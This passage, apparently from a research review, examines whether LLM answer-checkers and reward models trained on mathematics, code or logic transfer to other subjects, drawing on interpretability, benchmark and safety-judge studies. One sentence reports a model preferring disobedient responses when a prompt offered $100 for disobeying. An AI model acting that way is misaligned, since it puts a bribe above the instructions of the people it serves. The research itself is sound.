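Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked examples of the puzzle to test whether the mechanism existed before the training. Switching off the 33 heads disabled checking in this model too, but switching off the three heads had only a partial effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

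They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. This time they had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads, and even then the model usually recovered. It first marked the correct attempt as wrong, then wrote something like "Wait" and accepted it. In a general model, checking even this simple puzzle seems to involve many components, and writing more text gives the model another chance to check.

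### Matching a result against a target

The Countdown model checks an attempt by comparing its result with the target given in the question. This is reference-based checking, and the model doesn't seem to recheck its arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, the target was 46 and the model tried 87 − 38 − 3, which equals 46. It miscalculated the result as 113, which doesn't match the target, so it rejected a correct attempt.

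Steering along the probe's direction on the same problem made the model report success at 52, so steering can change the verdict without making it correct.

Lee and colleagues limit their claims to what they call context-based verification, where the text contains what the checker needs. They speculate that checking against general knowledge uses similar regions of activation space, but that different components may move activations there. If so, a model could detect legal and arithmetical errors in separate ways that both activate the same "incorrect" vectors. Those shared vectors would only express the verdict, and training on mathematics would not teach the model to find legal errors.

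### Why a model can add correctly and miss a wrong sum

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect arithmetic errors. Each solution added two single-digit numbers, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to complete a statement about whether the solution was valid. The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, the final answer, or both.

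To find which components produce the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated how much each connection in the network affected it. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce almost all of the models' behavior on this task. These included what they call consistency heads, which respond to whether the digits in the sum match those in the final answer.

A model that relies on these heads should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The table shows how often each model both rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct version. Random guessing would score 25%, and accepting every solution would score zero.

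| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in the sum and the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini-3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% |

Although all four models could calculate all of these sums correctly, the model specialized in mathematics was the worst at finding consistent errors. It was the best at finding inconsistent errors, so a developer who tested it only on those would have thought it an almost perfect checker.

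Bertolazzi and colleagues explain this by the order of the computations. The models compare digits in their middle layers, but a probe could generally read the correct sum only in higher layers. By the time the model computes that 5 + 8 is 13, it has already made the comparison. Phi-3-Mini was the only model in which a probe could read the sum fairly well in the middle layers, and it also missed the fewest consistent errors.

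An experiment tested the explanation by copying information from late layers to early ones. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, adding the layer 22 activations at the first digit of the sum to the layer 1 activations at the second digit raised accuracy on consistent errors by about 81 points, with little loss on the others. Similar changes helped the mathematics model and Phi-3-Mini considerably. These models could therefore compare numbers and do the sum, but the result of the sum arrived too late for the comparison.

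This limitation applies when a checker gives its verdict without writing out the calculation. If the checker first writes "5 + 8 = 13", the correct sum is available to it from the first layer when it processes the next token. The experiment may therefore be weak evidence about a process reward model that writes out its own calculation.

In another experiment, Bertolazzi and colleagues patched two to six consistency heads per model with attention patterns from problems where the error was only in the sum, and multiplied the patched attention by more than three. The models then caught many more consistent errors. This shows that these heads can control the verdict, but because the attention was amplified, it doesn't show how much they contribute at normal strength.

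### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

If a model checks an answer by redoing the calculation, how general its checking is depends partly on how it calculates. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that Llama3-8B and three other models do arithmetic with many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, rather than with a single procedure. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. For "226 − 68 =", many such neurons each slightly raise the probability of a set of numbers that includes 158, and together they make 158 the most likely answer.

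About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of Llama3-8B were enough for most of its arithmetic, and 91% of them matched a predefined pattern. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation. So even addition and subtraction are partly separate skills in this model, although they look like one subject in a math test.

Nikankin and colleagues tested how models solve arithmetic problems, not how they check answers, but their results fit those of Bertolazzi and colleagues. The correct answer became readable only from layer 16 of 32, which would also be too late for earlier layers to use in a comparison. A model can get most sums right without a general method, so a checker's high score in mathematics doesn't show that it has learned a general procedure for finding errors. The results may not apply to models that split numbers into digits, because the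 models in the study read numbers up to a certain size as single tokens.

### A correctness signal that does not improve reasoning

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for a direction that would make a model reason better. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters from scratch on a harder version of Countdown with six numbers, in which the model writes a marker whenever it abandons an attempt and returns to an earlier position. The model solved 71% of problems.

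They defined correctness in two ways: whether the model could still reach the target from its current position without going back, and whether its final answer was right. Probes for final-answer correctness performed well above chance early in the solution and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The late figure is unsurprising because by then the model has usually written the numbers that determine whether its answer is right.

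Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with three kinds of direction: one taken from the probes, one from the difference between average activations on correct and incorrect solutions, and one trained directly to make correct final answers more likely. They varied where, when and how strongly they applied each direction, and compared the model's solutions with and without steering.

None of the directions consistently helped. In the main comparison of steered attention heads, on 256 test problems, the best intervention corrected 5 wrong answers and made 3 right ones wrong. Steering all 22 available heads along the probe's direction corrected 3 answers and made 7 wrong. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The interventions changed the length of the model's solutions and how often it backtracked, but did not improve its reasoning.

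Ying and colleagues had a similar result on factual questions, where steering along their general truth direction slightly favored wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues built probes that predicted whether answers within a chain of reasoning were correct. They used the probes to decide when to stop the model and did not test steering.

These results are evidence against using such directions to improve answers, but weaker evidence about whether the model uses them to check its work. Adding a signal that means "this is going well" doesn't supply a missing step in a calculation, so a model could use the signal to decide whether to go back and still gain nothing when researchers add it. To test whether the model uses the signal for checking, researchers would have to measure whether steering changes the model's judgments of good and bad positions as expected.

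### Limits of the interventions so far

These experiments on checking all used arithmetic, except for the work on Gemma, which used trivia and sentence inference, and most used very small models. The largest model tested on checking arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had the least concentrated mechanism. A larger model trained on many subjects might contain a general checking circuit that a 3-million-parameter model would not need, or it might contain more specialized ones.

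Failure to find a single important component is also weak evidence against a general checker, because many interchangeable components may share the work. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of only 29 percentage points from about 95%, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Failed steering is similarly weak evidence, because steering adds one fixed vector and a model may need a different change for each problem.

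Ablation can mislead in the other direction. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examines a common way of switching off an attention head, which erases part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed the heads together. On a simple copying task, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Lee and colleagues avoided this mistake by zeroing the weights through which each head writes its output.

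Even a correct ablation may impair performance on more than the task being studied. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Huang found that switching off the most important heads did far more harm than switching off matched random ones. But the evidence that these heads were specific to the copying task was weak (*p* = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger repeat (*p* = 0.274). A head that seems to do checking may therefore do something more basic that checking requires.

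### What a cross-domain intervention would have to show

The most direct evidence for a general checker would be a component whose removal impairs checking in several unrelated subjects but leaves solving intact. Lee and colleagues showed something close to this within one puzzle. After the intervention, their model still found correct combinations but failed to recognize them. To test whether this result holds across subjects, researchers could identify a component using mathematics problems, switch it off, and measure the model's checking in law, medicine and history.

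*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could be used to test for a general checking component. The researchers identified the neurons most important to each of 46 tasks in six models, disabled them and measured the damage to other tasks. The neurons for language tasks were the most selective. Disabling them disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Disabling a general checking component would have to disrupt checking across subjects while leaving tasks other than checking largely intact.

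Several other kinds of component could produce part of that pattern, so the experiment needs controls. The table lists what each result would suggest.

| What gets worse when the component is off | What the component probably does |
|---|---|
| Checking in mathematics only | Finds errors specific to mathematics |
| Checking in every subject, but only when the correct answer is supplied | Matches answers against a reference |
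| Checking and unrelated yes-or-no judgments | Expresses verdicts |
| Checking and solving in every subject | Supplies knowledge or basic processing |
| Checking in every subject without a reference, and little else | Contributes to a general checking ability |

The test should use both right and wrong answers and report the AUROC, because disabling a component that only makes the model readier to say "wrong" could lower accuracy without affecting the model's ability to rank answers. Some of the wrong answers should be internally consistent, like the ten-year version of the limitation argument, or a head that only detects inconsistency could be mistaken for a general checker. Researchers should also measure how well the model solves questions it answers directly. A reasoning model checks its work as it goes, so disabling its checker would probably reduce its accuracy on long problems even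 if it could still solve each step as well as before.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* comes close to a cross-domain intervention. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, the model became worse at detecting its errors, and restoring the activations at the line break recovered much of this ability. They report that their main findings hold for trivia and sentence inference in two models, and suggest that the mechanism is domain-general. But the same position could hold a different signal for each task. A stronger test would remove the direction that encodes the model's verdict on trivia while the model checks sentence inferences, and measure whether the model still detects its errors.

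## Checkers trained on mathematics, code or logic and tested on other subjects

The most direct way to test whether checking transfers is to train a checker in one subject and try it in another. This measures what developers want to know, and the result doesn't depend on finding the right direction or component inside a model.

### How far gains from mathematics reach

Zeng and colleagues tested mathematics checkers on all 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, with up to 150 questions in each. The table shows how much two of these checkers changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a plain vote among 16 solutions. Math-Shepherd was trained on automatically generated step labels, and Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM on labels by human experts.

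| Subject | Plain vote (%) | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |

The checkers helped most in subjects where solutions involve calculation, so the gains in physics and chemistry may come from finding the same kinds of error as in mathematics. The changes in the other subjects are tiny. No gain in biology, psychology, history or philosophy exceeds one question out of 150, or 0.67 points.

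Weighted voting also hides a checker's weakness, because the result stays close to a plain vote when the checker's scores are unrelated to correctness. Best-of-*N* selection exposes the weakness more clearly because it takes the single highest-scoring solution, which such a checker picks more or less at random. With best-of-*N*, the mathematics checkers failed to beat a plain vote even in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, the subjects closest to mathematics. VersaPRM, the checker that Zeng and colleagues trained on all 14 subjects, beat the plain vote in every group of subjects.

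VersaPRM was trained on mathematics before it was trained on labels from many subjects. Another version, trained on those labels directly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did worse in mathematics but about equally well in the other subjects.

### What carries over from formal logic

Formal logic is a more promising source of general checking ability, because its rules don't depend on the subject. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FoVer, which uses logic software instead of people to label steps. For example, a solution might start from the premises A, "A implies B" and "B implies C". It first derives B from A and "A implies B". It then derives C from B, but wrongly cites "A implies B" instead of "B implies C".

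For each step, a program called Z3 looks for a case where everything the step cites is true but its conclusion is false. It finds none for the derivation of B, so that step is correct. For the derivation of C, it finds a case where A and B are true and C is false, so it labels the step wrong. C does follow from the original premises, but not from what the step cites.

Kamoi and colleagues collected 20,000 labelled steps from logic problems of this kind. They added 20,000 from formal proofs about school-level word problems, and checked the proofs with Isabelle, a proof assistant. Half the steps in each set were wrong. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to write "correct" or "incorrect" after each step.

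Both models became much better at finding wrong steps in ordinary mathematical solutions written in English. Llama's average AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.773 and Qwen's from 0.759 to 0.858. The models also had to choose the best of seven solutions on six tests further from the training data. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen solutions, and asterisks mark statistically significant gains over the untrained model.

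| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences (ANLI) | 26.4 | 30.0 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| Inference with misleading shallow cues (HANS) | 69.2 | 81.2* | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| Finding a free time slot | 90.4 | 97.2* | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 90.0 | 96.0* | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Sorting words | 41.6 | 46.8* | 28.8 | 29.6 |
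| MMLU-Pro questions without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

Averaged over the six tests, Llama gained 5.3 points and Qwen gained 0.9. Llama made all four significant gains, each on a task where the question supplies everything the checker needs. Neither model changed significantly on the exam questions, which require subject knowledge. This would be expected if FoVer improved how the models find errors but did not change their subject knowledge.

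One of the paper's examples is close to the six-year version of the limitation argument. A witness saw Sarah at the office from 11am to 2pm. The solution included the correct inference that she could have gone to an art show only after 2pm, but then gave "11am to 2pm" as the answer. The untrained Llama scored the step with the wrong answer 0.94, and the FoVer version scored it 0.06.

Training on formal proofs also made the model apply a formal standard of correctness. In another solution, a step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which did not affect the answer. The untrained model gave the step a score of 1.00, while the trained model gave it 0.68. This strictness could be a serious problem in law or history, where sound arguments often contain approximate statements.

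Training on ordinary mathematics helped less on these six tasks. Three Qwen checkers trained on mathematics, one of them also on code, averaged between 62.7% and 63.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 64.0%. One of them scored significantly higher than the untrained model on the exam questions, at 62.0% compared with 58.0%. Judging by their names, two of the three started from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, so the untrained general model isn't an exact baseline for them. Two Llama checkers trained on mathematics averaged 63.9% and 65.1%, compared with 62.4% for untrained Llama and 67.7% for FoVer.

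An earlier result agrees with FoVer's but is harder to interpret today. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues asked models to find the first wrong step in solutions to five kinds of problem, including word sorting and tracking shuffled objects. A small classifier trained on data from outside the test domain found mistakes better than a prompted large model.

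That was an easy standard to meet in 2023. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that models without reasoning training do poorly on all five tasks, while reasoning models can identify errors. A trained checker would now have to outperform a reasoning model with no special training in checking.

### Transfer between closely related tests

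None of FoVer's far tests included a checker trained on the test domain, so a transfer share cannot be calculated for them. But Kamoi and colleagues also trained Llama separately on each half of their data, and this experiment meets the formula's conditions for a fair comparison.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained a checker for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, using 20,904 competition-level problems and proofs. Three language models had labelled most of these, and people had audited samples. They compared this checker with one that other researchers had trained on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC). Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

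The table applies the formula, where *B* is accuracy before training, *T* is accuracy after training on the other dataset, and *D* is accuracy after training on data like the test data.

| Trained on | Tested on | *B* | *T* | *D* | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Logic problems in English | 39.2 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 71% |
| Formal logic | School mathematics in English | 87.6 | 86.8 | 90.4 | −29% |
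| ProofVerifier data | OPC proofs | 70.8 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 44% |
| OPC proofs | ProofVerifier test set | 71.6 | 64.6 | 76.8 | −135% |

The shares from Kamoi and colleagues are imprecise. If each test had 250 questions, as their large ones did, the logic checker lost only two questions in mathematics, and even the mathematics checker gained only seven. The gain in logic from training on formal proofs was not statistically significant. Still, the results give no reason to assume that transfer works equally well in both directions.

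The proof results are more surprising because both datasets contain natural-language proofs in mathematics, and the checker has to answer the same question about each. Yet the checker trained on OPC did worse than its own starting model on the other test. That test is fairly small, with 238 proofs from 51 problems, and the OPC checker had much less training data. The two datasets may also use different standards for when a gap in a proof counts as an error, in which case a checker could be equally skilled on both and still disagree with one set of labels.

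Yang and colleagues found that presentation alone affected ProofVerifier's advantage over the starting model, which fell from 5.2 points on the original test set to between 1.5 and 3.3 on variants in the style of forum posts, textbooks and research articles. The full training dataset included proofs that models had written from scratch, reworded, or completed after key steps were removed. When the researchers trained without this variety of methods, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 69.9%, below the starting model's 71.6%.

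That version kept only 32% of the data, so part of the fall may come from having fewer examples. But a version that kept 39% and restricted which models wrote the proofs fell only to 74.1%, so the type of variety seems to matter as well as the amount of data.

By the earlier estimate, a mathematics checker keeps roughly one eighth of its gain when it moves to law, but even a checker that moves between two sets of mathematical proofs may keep less than half. Some of the loss in law could therefore come from moving to any new dataset. Researchers could measure this by including a second mathematics dataset, with different question sources and labellers, in every test of transfer from mathematics.

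### Why the best type of checker changes

A checker can also fail in a new subject because its design suits mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of checker. Two judge whole solutions (outcome reward models) and two judge individual steps (process reward models). Each pair has a discriminative version and a generative version, which writes a critique before giving its verdict.

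In mathematics, discriminative checkers that scored each step did better than those that scored whole solutions, and the generative checkers beat both. When Lee and colleagues trained and tested the four types on the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, the discriminative step checker lost its advantage, the generative step checker was the worst of the four, and the generative whole-solution checker was the best overall. The generative whole-solution checker also did best on a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, both generative types beat both discriminative ones.

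They explain the change partly by the length of the solutions. A step checker that rejects a solution after one bad score has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution. Suppose it wrongly rejects a sound step 3% of the time, independently for each step. It would then accept 86% (0.97⁵) of sound five-step solutions, but only 54% (0.97²⁰) of sound 20-step ones.

Long solutions also give the solver more chances to make a mistake and then correct it. In ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with human step labels, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Step checkers did especially badly on these, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. They had learned from their training data that nothing after the first error can be right.

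Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in a step checker's log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. A whole-solution checker's error has a fixed bound, though this seems to follow largely from their assumption about its variance. The data only partly support the theory. Across subjects, the generative step checker's gain over plain voting fell as average solution length increased (a correlation of −0.61), but the discriminative one's gain hardly changed (−0.06).

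Noisy labels are another possible cause. People labelled the steps in the mathematics data, while an error-prone model from Zeng and colleagues labelled the data for the 14 subjects. When Lee and colleagues flipped step labels in the mathematics data, the discriminative step checker quickly got worse.

The generative step checker was robust to this noise but may have suffered from the way Lee and colleagues built its training set. Another model wrote critiques of the solutions, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. A critique of a long solution has many verdicts to match, so this filter removed many long solutions. It left 94,156 critiques for the step checker and 171,780 for the whole-solution checker. The step checker was therefore tested on longer solutions than most of those in its training set. But its performance didn't improve when the researchers tried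 cleaner labels and a looser filter, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The comparison between mathematics and the other subjects therefore changes the labels and solution lengths as well as the subject, and Lee and colleagues also used different starting models. It doesn't measure transfer from mathematics, because the training data covered all 14 subjects. It raises the possibility that the mathematics checkers in Zeng and colleagues' study failed in law partly because they scored each step and took the lowest score as the score for the whole solution. But this can't explain most of the failure, because VersaPRM scores solutions the same way and gained nearly 8 points in law.

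Lee and colleagues also trained checkers on one subject at a time. The discriminative checkers performed much worse than when trained on all 14 subjects, so examples from other subjects must have helped them. The generative checkers performed only slightly worse, and in some cases improved. This is probably because a discriminative checker has to learn from scratch how to turn activations into a score, which examples from any subject can teach it, while a generative checker gives its verdict in words whose meaning the model has already learned.

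### Large gains with simple explanations

The highest figure for transfer from code to a humanities subject comes from *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (2023), a study of instruction-following. Clymer, Baker and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B to choose the better of two responses and tested it under 69 changes of subject, difficulty, language or context. After training on Python problems, the model chose correctly on 84% of US history questions, which was 87% of the accuracy it could reach with training on history.

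Those two figures imply that a history-trained model would be right about 97% of the time. Measured from random guessing, the transfer share would be (84 − 50)/(97 − 50), or about 72%. But on many of the tests, simply choosing the response with lower perplexity (the one whose text the untrained model predicts better) did much better than guessing. Wrong answers are often less predictable than right ones, because there are more ways to be wrong.

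Clymer and colleagues report each gain over this rule as a fraction of the accuracy reached by training in the target domain. For large but ordinary shifts, which include the shift from code to history, training in another domain added 7% on average, and random guessing scored 24% below the rule. If target-trained accuracy was close to 100%, as it was for most shifts, the rule was right about 74% of the time and the model trained in another domain about 81%. That model then made about 7 of the 26 points of improvement possible over the rule, an average transfer share of roughly 27%.

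The same training failed on tests designed so that the right answer was less like ordinary internet text. For example, a model trained on standard questions preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 51% on these tests, no better than guessing. Across all 69 shifts, the trained model chose the right response on 66% of examples, but agreed slightly more often, on 70%, with the perplexity rule, which picks the response that is more predictable to the untrained model.

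It isn't clear that the models had learned to use perplexity itself. If they had, they should have relied on it more when it worked well in the training data, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest that training may instead draw the models' attention to features common in pretraining, such as a helpful tone, though they call their evidence for this weak.

They then selected 15 shifts on which standard training had transferred badly. On these, standard training gained 4% over the perplexity rule, out of a possible 48%, a transfer share of one twelfth. A method called Mass Mean Shift, which finds a direction in the model's existing activations instead of changing its weights, gained 12%, or one quarter. Within a single domain, standard training was more accurate, at 94% against 86%. Changing the model more seems to have made the checker fit its training domain more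 closely and work less well on others.

Training in general judging can also transfer to mathematics. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 250 pairs of proofs, one right and one wrong, written in Lean 4, a language in which software can check every proof. It compared judges trained on general preference data with models trained to write Lean proofs. A model passed a pair only if it chose the right proof in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best judge scored 44.4% and the best proof-writing model 24.4%. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that general reward-modelling ability transfers better than specialized training.

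However, in one fifth of the pairs the wrong answer was a Python program instead of a Lean proof, so a checker could reject it just by recognizing the language. The table lists these pairs separately and gives the average score for the other four kinds.

| Model | Main purpose of training | Python pairs (%) | Other pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General assistant | 72 | 52.0 |
| Selene-1-70B | Judging | 96 | 31.5 |
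| LMUnit-72B | Judging | 94 | 22.5 |
| CompassJudger-14B | Judging | 100 | 19.0 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | Judging | 96 | 16.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Judging | 80 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Code | 94 | 23.5 |
| Gödel-V2-32B | Writing proofs | 46 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Writing proofs | 48 | 17.5 |

Without the Python pairs, only one of the five judges clearly beat the best proof-writing model, and the average judge scored about 20%. The general advantage of judge training therefore came mostly from the easiest pairs. On wrong proofs that were long and elaborate, the five judges scored between 0% and 22%. Opus did best by a wide margin, but it also wrote or edited the wrong answers, which may have made them easier for it to recognize.

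The proof-writing models had no training in checking, so their low scores show that learning to write proofs doesn't automatically teach a model to judge them. The scores are weak evidence of how well specialized training in checking would work. Some of these models may have lost the ability to follow instructions for judging. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose correctly 94.9% of the time when the right proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it mostly chose the first proof. Its overall score is uncertain because the paper lists 9.4%, but its scores on the five kinds of pair average 23.6%.

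OpenAI's CriticGPT is an earlier example of apparent transfer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

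This shows that a critic trained on code can be useful elsewhere, but not how much the training on code contributed, because the same model might have found many of these errors without it. Measuring transfer would also require the rate of false objections outside code, since a critic that objected to every answer would find every error. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their critics sometimes invent bugs.

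### Three readings of a positive result

When a checker trained in one subject improves in another, it may have learned a skill for finding errors that applies to both. Or it may already have been able to recognize the errors, and training only taught it to report them. The two tests may also share a format, such as short steps followed by a one-word verdict, and the checker may have learned to handle that format.

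These explanations imply different results for legal checking. If training on mathematics teaches a skill, better mathematical data should improve legal checking, at least for errors that are visible in the text. If the training only brings out an existing ability, the checker will be limited by the legal knowledge already in the model and will probably accept mistakes the model would make. If the gain depends on format, it will shrink when a lawyer writes in continuous prose.

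The table lists four experiments that could separate the explanations and what each explanation predicts.

| Experiment | Learned skill | Existing ability | Shared format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the untrained model reason at length before its verdict | The trained checker stays well ahead | Most of the gap closes | Most of the gap closes if the prompt shows examples of the format |
| Train on only a few hundred examples | A small gain that grows with more data | Most of the full gain | Most of the full gain |
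| Train on the same examples with random labels | No gain | Little or no gain | Most of the gain remains |
| Put the test answers in a different format | The gain remains | The gain remains | The gain shrinks |

Of these studies, only the one by Yang and colleagues clearly compared a trained checker with a starting model that also reasons at length. Their checker, ProofVerifier, beat its starting model on OPC by 4.9 points at 8 billion parameters and by 11.1 at 32 billion. A difference in reasoning length is unlikely to explain these gains, so the gains are fairly good evidence that the checker learned a skill within mathematics. The untrained models in the FoVer experiment gave a verdict without writing any reasoning, and they might have scored closer to the trained checkers if they had reasoned at length first.

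Kamoi and colleagues found that 10,000 labelled steps worked about as well as 40,000, which suggests that FoVer's training brought out an ability the models already had. The gain was also smaller for stronger starting models. Across five tests, FoVer added 5.5 points to Llama 3.1 8B, 2.2 to Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.7 to the newer Qwen 3 4B. A stronger model may already report the errors it notices, leaving less for training to bring out. But the stronger models also started with higher scores, so they had less room to improve.

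Zeng and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether format explains the benefit of training on varied subjects. Starting from the same mathematics checker, they trained one version on only the mathematics questions in their MMLU-Pro data and another on a random selection of the same size from all subjects, in the same format. The version trained on mixed subjects did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so format alone can't explain the benefit. This comparison explains the success of VersaPRM, but not the small gains of mathematics checkers in other subjects.

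Zeng and colleagues also repeated the training with a checker based on Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, and it did worse than the Llama version. They attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge. If they are right, training on labels from many subjects can't make up for gaps in the starting model's knowledge, which fits the view that training mostly draws on existing ability.

In FoVer, the training steps contain logical symbols or formal code and the test solutions are in English, so a shared layout can't explain the gain. But both require the same two verdicts, which Kamoi and colleagues think helps explain why FoVer transferred well when earlier work that trained models to write symbolic reasoning transferred poorly. The untrained models may simply have been bad at giving a one-word verdict on each step.

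None of these studies tested transfer with random training labels. Lee and colleagues came closest by flipping some of the step labels, but they both trained and tested on mathematics. A random-label test would be fairly easy to run with FoVer, since 10,000 steps are enough. If a checker trained on random labels still became better at tracking shuffled objects, the improvement would have come from practice with the output format. If the gain disappeared, accurate labels must matter. Comparing the checker trained on accurate labels with a base model that reasons at length would then help show whether the checker had learned a new skill from them.

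## Judges compared across subjects and on minimally edited answers

Training a checker changes several things at once, which makes any gain in a new subject hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this by testing judges, which have had no such training. They can give many judges the same tasks in several subjects and compare the judges' rankings across subjects. If checking is a single skill, the models that judge well in one subject should judge well in the others, even after controlling for each model's knowledge. Researchers can also change one thing in an answer, such as its style or its truth, and record whether the verdict changes.

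### Rankings that change with the task and the language

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, ten general and three specially trained for this job, to classify requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe under a written policy. One set of requests was in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and another was in English and referred to slang or events from after July 2024. In a third set, Sorry-Bench, the judges decided whether a chatbot had complied with an unsafe request. People labelled all three sets.

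The judges' scores on the three sets were only weakly correlated, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest on the requests with new slang and events but was among the worst judges of the multilingual ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in Korean but seventh in Japanese. Some of these differences in rank are probably due to chance, since each language had only about 195 requests. With 13 judges, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

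Alloula and colleagues then looked for predictors of how well the ten general models judged. Scores on exam-style tests of knowledge had an average correlation of 0.62 with judging on the multilingual requests and 0.68 on the requests with new slang and events. But there were large exceptions, such as Tiny Aya, a model with 3 billion parameters that had the best score on the Korean knowledge test and was the worst judge of Korean requests. Scores for following instructions had no significant correlation with judging. The researchers found no consistent predictor across the three sets and recommend testing a judge in the language it will be used in.

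These figures don't show a judging skill beyond general knowledge, though they can't rule one out. If general knowledge were the only link between the two kinds of judging, we would expect a correlation of 0.62 × 0.68, or about 0.42. A study of 13 judges would usually fail to detect a correlation of that size.

Safety also differs from mathematics because the right verdict depends on the policy. When the researchers changed the policy, for example by declaring every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sex unsafe, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests, when they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the policy made almost no difference to their accuracy under the original one. But when the researchers kept the new rules and replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2, the judges adapted more than twice as well. They could evidently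 follow the rules, but the word "unsafe" seems to have triggered a standard they had learned in training. Such a judge will look skilled wherever its own standard matches the one used to grade it. A low score in a new subject may mean that the standard there is different, even if the judge understands the answers.

### Allowing for overall ability

Suppose the rankings had agreed. In an invented study of many models, skill at judging mathematics and skill at judging law have a correlation of 0.80. This looks like strong evidence for one checking skill, but larger and newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose each kind of judging also has a correlation of 0.90 with solving ability, measured by a broad exam. The partial correlation estimates how closely the two kinds of judging would be related among models with equal solving ability:

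*r*(M, L | S) = (*r*(M, L) − *r*(M, S) *r*(L, S)) / √((1 − *r*(M, S)²)(1 − *r*(L, S)²)).

Here M is judging mathematics, L is judging law and S is solving. The partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.81), or about −0.05, so overall ability accounts for the whole correlation. If each kind of judging correlated with solving at only 0.70, the partial correlation would be (0.80 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.61, and a shared judging skill would be a reasonable explanation.

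The partial correlation is sensitive to how accurately the exam measures solving ability. If a shorter exam, with more random error, lowered both correlations with solving from 0.90 to 0.80, the partial correlation would rise from −0.05 to 0.44, even though the judges had not changed. The partial correlation could also be too low. A reasoning model checks its own work while solving a problem, so controlling for solving ability may remove part of the checking skill that the study is meant to detect.

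Such a study also needs far more models than researchers usually test. With ten models, a partial correlation of −0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.6. A hundred independent models would narrow this to about 0.2 on either side. Models from the same developer often share training data, so the actual interval would be wider.

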